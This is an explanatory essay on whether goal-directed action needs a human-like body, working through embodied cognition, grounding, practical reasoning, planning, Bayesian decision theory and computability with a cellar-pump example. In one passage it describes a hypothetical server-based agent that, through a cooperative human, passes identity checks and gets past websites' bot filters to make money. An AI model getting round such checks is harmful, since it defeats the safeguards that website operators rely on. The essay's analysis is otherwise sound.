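# Does effective action in the world require a human-like body? The computations behind goal-directed action

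## What is the claim, and which objection does it answer?

Goal-directed action is behaviour that an agent selects because it expects that behaviour to bring about a particular state of the world. For example, someone might take an umbrella when the sky looks dark because they expect it to keep them dry. Such behaviour is effective action when it reliably succeeds across varied circumstances, however the agent produces it. Humans are the outstanding example. They use their bodies to learn about the world by looking at it and handling it, and their bodily needs give them reasons to act. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists have argued for decades about how much of this is essential to effective action.

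One position is that computation is the essential part of effective action. To act on a goal, an agent must infer the state of the world, predict what its actions will do, and choose means to its end. On this view, a silicon chip can do all of that without anything peculiar to human bodies. The claim answers a common objection that fears of an AI catastrophe are misplaced because a machine that lacks a body, or the kind of mind that human bodies give rise to, cannot act effectively in the world. What effective action requires is a separate question from whether machines are conscious or think the way people do, though people on both sides often confuse the two.

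The crude form of the objection is that "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us". *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of reasons for not worrying about AI, lists this as a common argument and dismisses it in one sentence for ignoring how connected the modern world is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the same reply in more detail. A robotic body is one channel of influence, and others run through software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. An effector is anything through which an agent changes the world, such as a motor, a payment or a message that leads a person to act.

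The 2026 paper's examples are ReAct, a method by which a language model (a program that learns to predict text) combines written reasoning with actions in a test environment, and Toolformer, a model that learns when to call other software and how to use the results. The paper acknowledges that neither establishes that such a model could run critical infrastructure reliably, which seems right. The reply answers the objection about hands, but more careful objectors grant that a model can have effectors (means of acting on the world) and doubt that it would know what to do with them.

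### Rao's objection and the replies to it

The technology writer Venkatesh Rao makes the case carefully in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. His examples of current AI, GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, date the essay. A user called PointlessOne shared it on the forum LessWrong on 21 August 2022, in a link post with the same title.

Rao accepts that drones may kill more efficiently than guns, that software may misread X-rays and that trading algorithms may lose billions, but he treats these as ordinary engineering risks. He objects to what he calls "special" fears, which picture an AI with a superhuman version of some human trait such as intention, self-awareness or general intelligence. He argues that such traits make sense only for an entity that there is "something it is like to be", a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat. In Rao's view, such an entity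 has to experience a world, which means sorting what it perceives into itself and everything else, and building maps of both. An infant can do this because there is a world around it to discover. The scraped contents of the internet, he says, are not about the world in the way an infant's visual field is. He concludes that a model that learns from them has at best something like a dream, with no space, distance or matter in it, and so cannot be the kind of thing the special fears describe.

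Rao's essay argues for structured experience more than for bodies. A body is the obvious source of such experience, but he does not think a robot is the only one. He names two helpful properties that robots can have, situatedness and embodiment. Situatedness means having a boundary and a position in space and time, and embodiment means having matter inside that boundary that the machine seeks to protect, grow or perpetuate. Yet he also allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and never had a body. Nor does he object to silicon. He imagines engineers replacing a salamander's neurons one by one with circuits, finds no good reason why the animal must lose its inner life along the way, and stipulates for the sake of argument that computation can support experience.

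Most of this concerns consciousness, which does not decide whether an action succeeds. The step that bears on action is Rao's claim that internet data do not allow the kind of efficient fit to a world that could drive capable agents. Leaving consciousness aside, this is an empirical claim that a system that learns from the internet will not form a world model good enough to act on. A world model here is information inside an agent from which one could predict the effects of its actions. Whether the empirical claim is true does not depend on whether Rao is right about experience.

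The most damaging reply on LessWrong came from Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, who granted for the sake of argument that a powerful agent needs training in a robot body. In that case, he argued, people can build robots and train it that way, and sooner or later somebody will. In a comment that another reader copied under Rao's essay, Byrnes asked which of three things Rao believed: that nobody will ever make AI that way, that such an AI would not want to crush humanity, or that it would not be able to.

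He answered, roughly, that the robot route depends on a string of very unlikely developments, and that any AI it produced would pose a familiar kind of engineering problem, comparable at worst to dealing with sharks or a virus. His reason was that agency does not grow in proportion to computing power, so a hundred times more computation does not make an agent a hundred times more capable in the world. He suspects that the returns level off somewhere near the human level. This objection is separate from the one in the essay, because it depends on how predictable the world is and would apply just as well to a machine with an excellent body.

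*Responding to 'Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism'*, a longer reply by the LessWrong user ukc10014, treats talk of "what it is like" as a more confusing way of asking whether current systems understand anything. In its example, a language model has worked out from a text that a worker has died, and its owner has given it a credit card. The reply asks whether the model could find a florist's website and send flowers to the family and, if so, whether it would need an inner life to do it. It allows that a system without a physically grounded model of the world might hit obstacles everywhere, but adds that such a system could still break things in trying. This last point adds little, because breaking things by accident is not effective action and Rao had already accepted that clumsy software can do harm.

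Rao joked that a printed bus timetable "thinks 1000 moves ahead", to mock the idea that looking further ahead means being more intelligent. One commenter replied that when roadworks close the street on Monday, the timetable is wrong and has no way to correct itself. The joke is a sound objection to measuring intelligence by counting moves, but the reply shows why effective action has to mean success across varied circumstances, which a timetable cannot achieve.

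### The argument in premises

The case against the objection, with its hidden parts showing, goes like this. The questions in italics are the ones that test each step.

1. Effective action requires certain computations: inferring the state of the world, predicting what actions will do, and choosing means to an end. (*What does an agent have to work out in order to act on a goal?*)
2. These computations are computable, and versions of them good enough for action are tractable. (*Can a digital computer do this work in principle?* and *Can it be done fast enough in a world too complex to predict exactly?*)
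3. What is computable does not depend on the material that does the computing. (*Can a digital computer do this work in principle?*)
4. Beyond these computations, effective action needs only some inputs from the world and some outputs that change it. Whatever else people get from their bodies, an agent can get in another way or do without. (Five questions test this; they follow below.)
5. So effective action does not require a human body. (*What have systems without bodies done in the world, and what do they still depend on?*)

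A computation, here, is a step-by-step transformation of inputs into outputs by rules that depend only on the input's pattern. Something is computable if a Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, can work it out in finitely many steps, with no limit on time or memory. It is tractable if a real machine could have enough time and memory to do it. Some problems are computable but far from tractable, so the second premise needs both words. The first premise has a precursor in the practical syllogism, the old philosophical account of reasoning from a goal, and a belief about how to achieve it, to an action.

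The conclusion does not follow without the fourth premise, which is easy to leave out. The first three show at most that silicon could do the work of neurons. A silicon brain that had spent twenty years growing up inside a humanoid robot would satisfy all three, and it would have a body. Even if the computations can run on any material, they may still need other things. In the essay, Rao grants, at least for argument's sake, that the material does not matter, but denies that these other things are available.

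Much of the disagreement is therefore about premise 4, which could be false for several reasons. An agent might need a body to tell which facts matter to a decision (*Can a program tell what is relevant without being alive?*). The body might hold skills that no set of rules captures (*What does the body contribute to skilled action, and can it be replaced?*), and people with unusual bodies provide evidence about this (*What do people who lack limbs, sight or bodily feedback show?*). It might be the only good source of knowledge about physical things (*Can a system trained on text and images know enough about the physical world?*). Or it might be the source of goals (*Do goals have to come from a living body?*). These possibilities are independent, and the argument fails if any one of them holds for the kinds of action that matter.

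### What "having a body" can mean

The word "body" covers at least four different things in this debate.

| Sense | What it takes | Something that has it | Something that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal coupling | Some inputs from the world and some outputs that change it, by whatever channel | A program with a login to a bank | A program on a sealed computer whose output nobody reads |
| A physical shape | A bounded thing in one place, with sensors and moving parts | A factory robot | The program with the bank login |
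| A human-like history of sensing and moving | Years of seeing, touching and handling things, from infancy on | An adult who has since become paralysed | A factory robot |
| A living, self-maintaining organism | A system that keeps itself going and dies if it fails | A bacterium | A factory robot |

The sentence "a machine without a body cannot empty a bank account" is true if "body" means causal coupling, since a program with no inputs and no outputs cannot empty anything, but false if "body" means a physical shape, since software with the right login can move money. Someone who defends the sentence in the first sense and then concludes that AI systems must be harmless until they have limbs has switched to the second sense. Both sides accept the need for causal coupling, and their disputes concern the other three senses.

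Embodied cognition is a family of views on which the content or workings of thought depend on parts of the body beyond the brain. In the weak form, the body influences thinking. People might, for instance, have the concepts they have because they walk upright and grasp things with their hands. In the strong form, the body is part of thinking. When a child adds on her fingers, for example, the fingers hold the running total that she would otherwise have to keep in memory.

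Even the strong form is a thesis about how certain creatures think. To reach the objection, one must add that the same results can't be achieved any other way. That claim needs its own argument, because a pocket calculator reaches the same sum as the child who counts on her fingers. It might be correct for some abilities and wrong for others.

### Grounding with and without a body

The other common term is grounding, the connection by which an internal symbol or state is about something in the world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, compared an ungrounded system to a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Many people who say that AI needs a body mean that it needs grounding and that only a body can provide it.

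In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) accept the first half of that and reject the second. They define an agent as anything that senses an environment and acts in it in a continuing loop, so that its outputs affect its later inputs, and embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. They take five established definitions of intelligence and derive four properties that together satisfy all of them: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They then ask whether each property requires a body.

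Motivation requires a ranking of states as better or worse. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so it must come from something outside the symbols, but that need not be an organism. On this view, staying alive is one hard, long-running goal, and a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also supply the ranking. Prediction does not even require grounding, on the same view, because language models predict text extremely well from its statistics. Understanding causality requires interaction, because an agent has to act and see what changes, but the environment only needs consistent rules and can be digital. Learning from experience requires a way to value states and a way to move towards the better ones. Programs that taught themselves to play chess and Go at a superhuman level had both.

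The argument is weakest in its definition of embodiment. An obvious objection is that computers are embodied too, since a server sits somewhere in space. Ma and Narayanan answer that the same computation can run on different hardware. That is true, but by the same test the program that controls a robot arm is not embodied either. The robot must then differ from the server in its sensors and motors, that is, in the kind of causal coupling it has. The paper therefore supports a narrower and safer conclusion than its title suggests, namely that an intelligent agent need not have a robot-like physical shape. It responds only briefly to the idea that intelligence requires a living organism, saying that survival is a goal like others.

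They also describe a possible agent of this kind, a language model that runs on a server, keeps files as its memory, writes its own tools and browses the internet. A cooperative human gives it a goal, such as making a certain amount of money in a fixed time, and does whatever it asks, including transferring money, passing identity checks and getting past websites' bot filters. All the ideas have to come from the agent. This is only a thought experiment, and it assumes that computing power and energy cost almost nothing, but it is a fair test of whether planning needs a body. It is a less clear test of whether acting needs one, because the agent relies on the human's body.

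Ma and Narayanan concede the most on physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects fall, slide and fit together. They first argue that intelligence does not require it, since an agent can master a wholly digital environment without it. They then argue that a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound, given enough data and computing power. But they admit that this is extremely inefficient and that embodied experience "may be the only tractable way to model physical intuition". They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodied systems.

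The concession does little harm to their thesis. It matters more when the question is about action in the world, because an agent that wants a bridge built must know something about loads or rely on somebody who does. The first answer doesn't help there. The second amounts to saying that, for physical knowledge, the "computable" half of premise 2 may hold but the "tractable" half may fail unless the agent has a body. Whether that is so is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what systems have learned from text, images and video.

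*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) starts from the opposite side. The July preprint, by an author at a law firm in New Delhi, sets out twenty-three constraints on general intelligence and argues that none reduces to any other. Embodiment is one of the six it treats at length, and the opening statement is the strong form of embodied cognition, which holds that physical limits, metabolic cost and the coupling of sensing to movement are "constitutive" of intelligence. In the table's terms, this claim is mostly about history and living organisms, so it could be true alongside everything Ma and Narayanan say about spatial presence.

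One line of evidence comes from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who hold that people build abstract ideas out of bodily ones, so that understanding is a kind of grasping and "more" is "up". Another comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who described patients who could still reason logically but made systematically bad decisions after losing the bodily signals that normally accompany choices. Bakshi also addresses recent robot models such as OpenVLA and pi-0, and counts it as a real advance that they learn from recordings of real robots in motion. But their grasp of words like "cup" and "gently" still comes largely from web text and captioned images, with movement added afterwards, whereas a child learns to handle cups before it learns to talk about them.

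None of this bears directly on the objection. Damasio's patients had lost part of a system that had always relied on bodily signals, so they provide good evidence about people but little evidence about a system that never had those signals. The point about robots concerns the order of learning, which matters to effective action only if it changes what the robot can do. Bakshi does cite one practical shortfall, that control policies learned in simulation transfer imperfectly to real machines, but this counts against simulators more than against learning language first.

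Bakshi's conclusion is milder than the opening statement. The strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence", and the defensible version is that bodily experience provides cognitive structures which training on language alone does not. Bakshi also argues that embodiment is neither sufficient nor necessary for grounding, because a robot with faulty sensors could be badly grounded, and a system could connect its symbols to the world through instruments that are nothing like a living body. Ma and Narayanan agree that grounding is possible without a body, but they hold that embodiment entails grounding.

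The more important disagreement for action is whether a system without bodily experience lacks some ability as a result. Bakshi adds a constraint to the list only if lacking the property would keep a system from general competence in some non-trivial class of domains. For embodiment, the obvious candidate for such a class is handling physical objects, which Ma and Narayanan think may be tractable to learn only with a body.

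## What does an agent have to work out in order to act on a goal?

In *On the Motion of Animals*, Aristotle asks why people sometimes act on what they think and sometimes don't. He compares acting to drawing a conclusion. Combining two premises about how things are produces new knowledge, while combining premises about something to do produces an action. In one of his examples, a man needs a covering. A coat is a covering, so he needs a coat. He ought to make what he needs, so he makes a coat. If making the coat requires an earlier step, and that step requires another, he works back to something he can do immediately and starts there.

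Aristotle sorts the premises into two kinds, "of the good and of the possible". One kind identifies something worth having, and the other a way to get it. Later philosophers called this pattern the practical syllogism, a name Aristotle never used, and usually treated it as a model of human deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), he meant it to explain what sets any animal moving, even an insect, and only the coat example involves deliberation. Some scholars disagree, but on both readings an agent needs a goal and some information about what would achieve it here and now.

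For example, suppose a householder instructs a program to keep a cellar dry, using an electric pump that keeps out the groundwater. The program can read a meter on the pump, send messages and place orders, but it has no moving parts. One evening the water starts to rise, which means the pump has a fault. In Aristotle's form, the program might reason that the cellar is to stay dry and that a new pump would keep it dry, and conclude by placing an order with the supplier.

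### Goals, beliefs and the logic that connects them

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe revived the practical syllogism in *Intention* (1957). She held that practical reasoning ends in the action itself, and that the premises show the point of the action. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) explains that she complained that philosophers treated practical reasoning as ordinary reasoning that happens to end in "I ought to do such-and-such".

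She also denied that the agent's desire is one of the premises. A farmer who goes to Hereford because the market there has good Jersey cows has one premise, the fact about the market. Her wish for a cow determines what she does with that fact. Small adds that a farmer who wanted to ruin the farm might stay away from Hereford because of the same fact. Likewise, a program with the goal of flooding the cellar could use all of the helpful program's information about pumps.

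*Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (Thompson, 1998) summarises Anscombe's use of a shopping list to illustrate the difference between goals and beliefs. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what is in the basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, she changes what is in the basket. The cellar program needs both kinds of list. It should correct its record of the water level when the record doesn't match the cellar, and act on the cellar when the cellar doesn't match its goal.

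It is harder to say what makes a practical inference good. Ordinary logic is enough when there is only one way to reach the goal. If the cellar will stay dry only if the pump has power, then "the cellar will stay dry" implies "the pump will have power." But most means are sufficient without being necessary. A new pump would keep the cellar dry, and so might a clean filter, so the goal does not logically imply either one. Yet it would be odd to call someone irrational for choosing one when the other might also have worked.

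Anthony Kenny's solution was a separate logic for practical reasoning. *Validity and Practical Reasoning* (Mitchell, 1990) identifies Kenny's main statements of it as a 1966 article and a chapter of his 1975 book *Will, Freedom and Power*. Kenny wanted rules that would never lead from a plan that would satisfy a person's desires to one that would not, just as the rules of ordinary logic never lead from truths to a falsehood. He called the property these rules preserve satisfactoriness.

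The rules for getting from a goal to a plan are those of ordinary logic in reverse. "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so an agent who wants to hug someone can plan to hug Fred. Likewise, "the pump works" and "a working pump keeps the cellar dry" together entail "the cellar stays dry", so an agent who wants a dry cellar can plan to get the pump working.

Small sets out Anscombe's three objections to Kenny's rules. The first is that they leave out means that are necessary but not sufficient. Power alone won't keep the cellar dry, so the rules don't license keeping the power on, although any sensible agent would. The second is that they allow arbitrary extras, since ordering a pump and a grand piano would satisfy the goal just as well as ordering a pump. Her deepest objection was that practical reasoning doesn't need a special logic, because it can use the same conditional statements as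 theoretical reasoning. If certain substances in the soil make plants grow, a theorist who finds them there can predict growth, and a gardener who wants growth can put them there.

Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, also holds that ordinary logic is enough, though for a different reason. He argues that statements of intention such as "I will do A" can appear in ordinary deductions alongside statements of fact. But when there are several ways to reach a goal, he thinks the choice between them expresses a preference rather than a deduction, and we can judge it as rash or well considered.

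Anscombe's last objection seems right, and it matters for building agents. A program that has the information to predict the effects of its actions can use the same information to plan. The piano example shows that this leaves out a measure of how much better one sufficient plan is than another.

### How a further premise can overturn a sound conclusion

Deduction is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. If all pumps of this make run on electricity, and this is one of them, then it runs on electricity, whatever else turns out to be true. Practical inference lacks this property because it is defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines a defeasible argument as one that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so further information can defeat it.

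In one of Anscombe's examples, a man over sixty has learned that vitamin X is good for men his age and that pigs' tripes are rich in it. When he sees some, he takes a helping. Small points out that many facts could make this a mistake. The man may be a vegetarian, or already full, or the tripes may be somebody else's dinner. None of these facts shows that a premise was false. Aristotle allowed for such cases by saying that the action follows only if nothing prevents it.

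Suppose the cellar program reasons from three premises: the pump's filter is blocked, a neighbour knows how to clean it, and the neighbour is always glad to help. The obvious conclusion is to message the neighbour asking for help. If we add a fourth premise, that the neighbour is away until Sunday, the conclusion no longer follows, even though the first three are still true.

New information can also defeat a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe the opposite, from undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose the program takes a low reading on the flow meter as a sign that the motor has failed. A camera image of the motor turning would be a rebutting defeater. Learning that the meter sticks at low readings would be an undercutting defeater. The program could no longer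 infer from the reading that the motor has failed, but it would still have no reason to think the motor works.

*Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) argues that even the inference from a goal to the only means of achieving it can be overridden, because a rational plan may sacrifice some of the agent's desires to others. If the only pump for sale cost 1,500 and a flood would do 1,000 worth of damage, the owner would do better to let the cellar flood.

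An agent therefore has to do at least three things. It has to deduce what follows from what it knows, for example that a neighbour who is away until Sunday can't clean the filter tonight. It also has to estimate what it doesn't know, such as which part of the pump has failed, and choose among the available means. Aune thinks Aristotle's account was on the right track but inadequate for decisions under uncertainty, where probabilities are crucial. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, similarly argues that deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, covers only a small part of practical reasoning, which also includes planning, committing to a plan and carrying it out.

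### STRIPS and the search for a plan

Planning was the first of these jobs that researchers wrote down in a form close to the practical syllogism. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a planning program that represents the world as a list of statements. Each action has preconditions, which are the statements that must be true before it, and effects, which are the statements it adds to the list or deletes from it. Two of the cellar program's actions would look like this.

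| Action | Preconditions | Statements added | Statements deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the neighbour to clean the filter | The neighbour is at home; the filter is blocked; the account holds 20 | The pump works | The filter is blocked; the account holds 20 |
| Order a replacement unit | The supplier has one in stock; the account holds 200 | The pump works | The filter is blocked; the motor is broken; the account holds 200 |

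Given the goal "the pump works", the planner searches for an action that adds that statement. If the action's preconditions are already on the list, the plan is complete. If one is missing, it becomes a new goal, and the planner searches for an action that achieves it. If the account is empty, for instance, the planner might find an action that moves money into it. The coat-maker reasons the same way, working back from the coat to the first thing he can do. The goal corresponds to Aristotle's premise of the good, and an action whose preconditions are satisfied corresponds to the premise of the possible.

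Defeat is easy to represent in this scheme. When the neighbour goes away, "the neighbour is at home" is removed from the list, so the search can no longer use the first action and returns the second. The method doesn't depend on what kind of body the agent has. Fikes and Nilsson's research group developed STRIPS for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms, but the planner would treat "push the box" and "send a message" the same way.

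The planner above depends on whoever writes its preconditions. It can respond to the neighbour's absence because someone thought to list it, but if the neighbour is at home with a broken wrist, the planner will still send the message. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this qualification problem in the 1960s. An agent has to presume that an action will work once a short list of prerequisites is met, because the list of things that could go wrong is endless. STRIPS also uses a related shortcut, leaving every statement unchanged unless an action explicitly adds or deletes it. The relevance problem is how an agent could notice the unlisted facts that matter without checking everything.

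### Choosing without knowing which fault it is

STRIPS also assumes that the agent knows the state of the world. So far, the cellar program has had the information that the filter was blocked. More realistically, it would have only the information that the pump has one of two faults, a failed motor or a blocked filter. Suppose that, in pumps of this make, the fault is the motor 30% of the time and the filter 70% of the time. The program starts with these prior probabilities. The meter then gives a low reading, which has probability 0.9 if the motor has failed and 0.5 if the filter is blocked.

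Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation in the light of the reading. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, it is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e),

where P(h | e) is the probability of h given e, and P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence, added up over all the hypotheses. The result is easiest to see with a hundred faulty pumps. Thirty have failed motors, and 27 of those give a low reading. Seventy have blocked filters, and 35 of those do. So 62 pumps in all give a low reading, and in 27 of them the motor has failed. The probability of motor failure has risen from 0.3 to 27/62, or about 0.44.

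This number is not enough to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. A replacement unit costs 200, including fitting, and fixes both faults. The neighbour charges 20 for a cleaning, which fixes only the blockage. If the pump stays broken, the cellar floods, causing 1,000 in damage.

The standard rule for combining probabilities with costs is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action a, given evidence e, is

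EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, e) × U(o),

which means multiplying the utility U of each possible outcome o by its probability and adding up the results. Here the outcomes are all losses of money, and if we assume that the owner minds each unit of money equally, the best plan is the one with the lowest expected loss.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Order a replacement at once | 200 | 200 |
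| Have the filter cleaned and leave it at that | 20 + 0.44 × 1,000 | about 455 |
| Have the filter cleaned, check the pump, and order a replacement if it still fails | 20 + 0.44 × 200 | about 107 |

The last plan is the best one if the check is free and reliable and there is time for both steps before the flood. The program would not have found this plan by searching for the best single action, because cleaning looks like a bad choice when considered without the actions that can follow it.

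If we add the premise that the neighbour is away, both plans that involve cleaning drop out, and the best remaining choice is to order a replacement at once, for 200. The probabilities of the two faults haven't changed, but the plan has, and the expected loss has nearly doubled. The formula therefore needs no special logic to handle the defeat of a practical inference, because its result can change when the information does. But the result can't reflect a consideration that nobody has put into the formula.

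The meter reading, by contrast, made no difference to what the program should do. Cleaning first is better than ordering at once as long as the probability of motor failure is below 0.9. That probability was 0.3 before the reading and 0.44 after it, and it would have fallen to about 0.08 if the reading had not been low, so in all three cases the program should message the neighbour.

The reading matters only when the program can't wait and see. Suppose a storm is due overnight and there is time for just one action. Without the meter, the program should order a replacement, because cleaning has an expected loss of 320. It should still order one after a low reading, but after any other reading the expected loss from cleaning falls to about 99, which makes cleaning the better choice. An agent has to work out which unknowns could change what it does, as well as how likely each of them is.

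### Markov decision processes

Acting on a goal usually takes more than one decision. The agent observes something, updates its probabilities, chooses an action, carries it out, and then observes the result, which starts the loop again. The cellar program follows this loop when it messages the neighbour, gets the reply "back on Sunday", and orders a replacement instead.

The standard mathematical description of such problems is the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

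- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- for each state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, which is negative when the action has a cost;
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the world got there. A solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The best policy satisfies an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

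V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here V(s) is the value of state s, the total reward an agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. This value equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. An agent can work backwards from the end, like the coat-maker.

In this form the agent always knows what state it is in, as a chess player does. The cellar program doesn't, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent can't base its policy on the true state, so it uses a belief, which is a probability for every possible state. After every action, it updates the belief by working out which states the action is likely to have led to, then applying Bayes' rule to what it observes.

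In the cellar, the belief after the low reading is 0.44 for a failed motor and 0.56 for a blocked filter. The neighbour's cleaning fixes a blocked filter but not a failed motor, so the belief becomes 0.44 for a failed motor and 0.56 for a working pump. The check then shows whether the best action is to order a replacement for 200, because the motor has failed, or to do nothing, because the pump works. Working back to the start, with γ at 1 because the whole process takes only a few days, gives a cost of 20 for the cleaning plus 0.44 times 200, which is the 107 in the table.

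The definition allows any kind of action and observation. They could be the forces at a robot's joints and the images from its camera, or purchase orders and meter readings. Of the four senses of "body" in this debate, the formalism requires only causal coupling. This gives some support to the claim that the task itself does not require a body.

The support is limited, however, because the definition takes so much as given. The cellar example stated the possible faults, the available actions, the probabilities and the costs. A real agent has to obtain this information, and the serious arguments for a body are mostly arguments that an agent without one couldn't obtain it. Even with this information, a machine might not be able to compute the best policy, or to compute it quickly enough to use.

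### The objection that skill is not reasoning in steps

People rarely do anything like this when they act. A good driver doesn't list the possible states of the road, and a carpenter doesn't multiply probabilities by utilities before each stroke of the plane. Two philosophers used this observation to object to the whole account.

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that acting intelligently can't always require thinking first about what to do. Such thinking is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act required intelligent thinking beforehand, that thinking would require more thinking before it, and nobody could ever start. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts about it.

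Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that people follow explicit rules when they start learning a skill, but stop relying on them as they become experts and instead respond directly to the situation. If he was right, a theory that explains expertise in terms of rules and calculation describes how beginners act rather than how experts do.

The usual reply is that the formulas specify what an agent has to achieve but not how. Suppose the cellar program contained only a fixed rule: when the water rises, message the neighbour; if the neighbour can't come, or the pump still fails after a cleaning, order a replacement. This program never calculates a probability, but at the prices given, and as long as there is time for a second step, it does what the expected-utility calculation recommends. Bayes' rule and the utility formula explain why the fixed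 rule works and when it will stop working. If the storm is due overnight and the meter reading is low, there is time for only one action, and the program should order a replacement, but under the fixed rule it would message the neighbour. If the supplier cut the price of a replacement to 30, the program should order one at once even with time to spare, because cleaning first would cost about 33 on average, but it would still send for the neighbour.

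This also deals with Ryle's regress, because an agent can meet the standard without first thinking about it. Aristotle similarly observed that people skip obvious premises. Someone who thinks walking is good for man, for example, "does not dwell upon" the fact that he is a man. Aristotle added that we do things quickly when we do them without reflection. Anscombe, too, wrote that the practical syllogism would be "quite absurd" as a description of actual mental processes. She thought it described an order present whenever someone acts with an intention.

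Her example was a man who moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply with poison, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. He need not have thought through these steps, but he would give them as answers if someone kept asking him why. Thompson notes that these answers go from means to end, the reverse of the order in which the man would have planned.

Anscombe supports the reply only up to a point. As Small explains, she held that the man knows this order without having to observe himself. It is part of his own understanding of what he is doing, not just a pattern that an observer can find in his behaviour. Small goes further and argues that perception and skill belong inside practical reasoning. Someone who accepts this could agree that the cellar program produces the right messages and still deny that it reasons practically. But that would be a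 disagreement about what reasoning is, and effective action requires only that the messages go out when they should.

The more serious difficulty is that the reply weakens the premise that effective action requires certain computations, which is the first premise of the argument that action needs no human body. If the formulas are only a standard, effective action requires only behaviour that comes close enough to meeting that standard across varied circumstances, and explicit calculation is one way to produce such behaviour. A fixed rule can sometimes produce it without a world model. In a skilled person, trained reflexes or the springiness of muscles and tendons might produce some of it without anything that deserves to be called inference. Dreyfus's objection then becomes the question of whether a machine without those muscles and reflexes could meet the same standard by other means.

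## Can a digital computer do this work in principle?

The formulas for belief and choice set a standard that an agent's behaviour has to come close to. Whether a computer can do this depends first on what computers can work out, given as much time and memory as they need. Logicians answered much of that question in the 1930s.

A "computer" was then a person who did calculations for a living by following what logicians call an effective method, such as long division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions and produces its result in finitely many steps. A person can carry it out with only pencil and paper and needs no insight or ingenuity to do so.

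In 1936 Alan Turing proposed an exact replacement for this informal idea, a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. It is also named after Alonzo Church, who had independently proposed a definition that didn't mention machines. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "effective method" is an informal notion, but there is good evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* recounts that logicians formalised the notion in several very different ways and were surprised to find that every version defined the same functions.

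Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine given a description of that machine on its tape. An ordinary digital computer is a universal machine with limited memory. What can be computed therefore does not depend on the material that does the computing. A clerk with a pencil is far slower than a silicon chip, but with enough time and paper could compute anything the chip can.

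### Procedures and physical processes

The Church-Turing thesis is about methods that a clerk could follow. The physical Church-Turing thesis makes the much stronger claim that a Turing machine could simulate any physical process. This stronger claim may be true, but it doesn't follow from the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some modern claims under the same name are only distantly related to what Church and Turing proposed. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) treats the physical thesis as an assumption that links physics to computer science.

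Nobody has refuted the physical thesis either. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, which discusses a technical obstacle to simulating certain particles, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a piece of physics isn't noncomputable just because the first attempt to simulate it failed. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, add that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on some infinity, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in nature. They do take radioactive decay as evidence of something noncomputable, because it is random. But if an agent needed randomness, its designer could connect the computer to a Geiger counter.

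The argument that action needs no human body does not depend on the physical thesis. It requires a computer to perform certain tasks, and a computer can perform a task without simulating whatever normally performs it. The cellar program can decide whether to order a pump without simulating its owner's brain, let alone the universe. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can adequately model complex systems such as brains. If they are right, this rules out copying a brain, but it affects other designs only to the extent that acting requires predicting such systems.

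Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands distinguish between a process that people can model computationally and a process that is itself a computation. Their example, the Watt governor, keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outwards and close the steam valve. Engineers can describe this with equations and simulate it, but most people would say that the governor just follows its physical design and doesn't compute anything. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think that claims about the computability of cognition should be claims about modelling.

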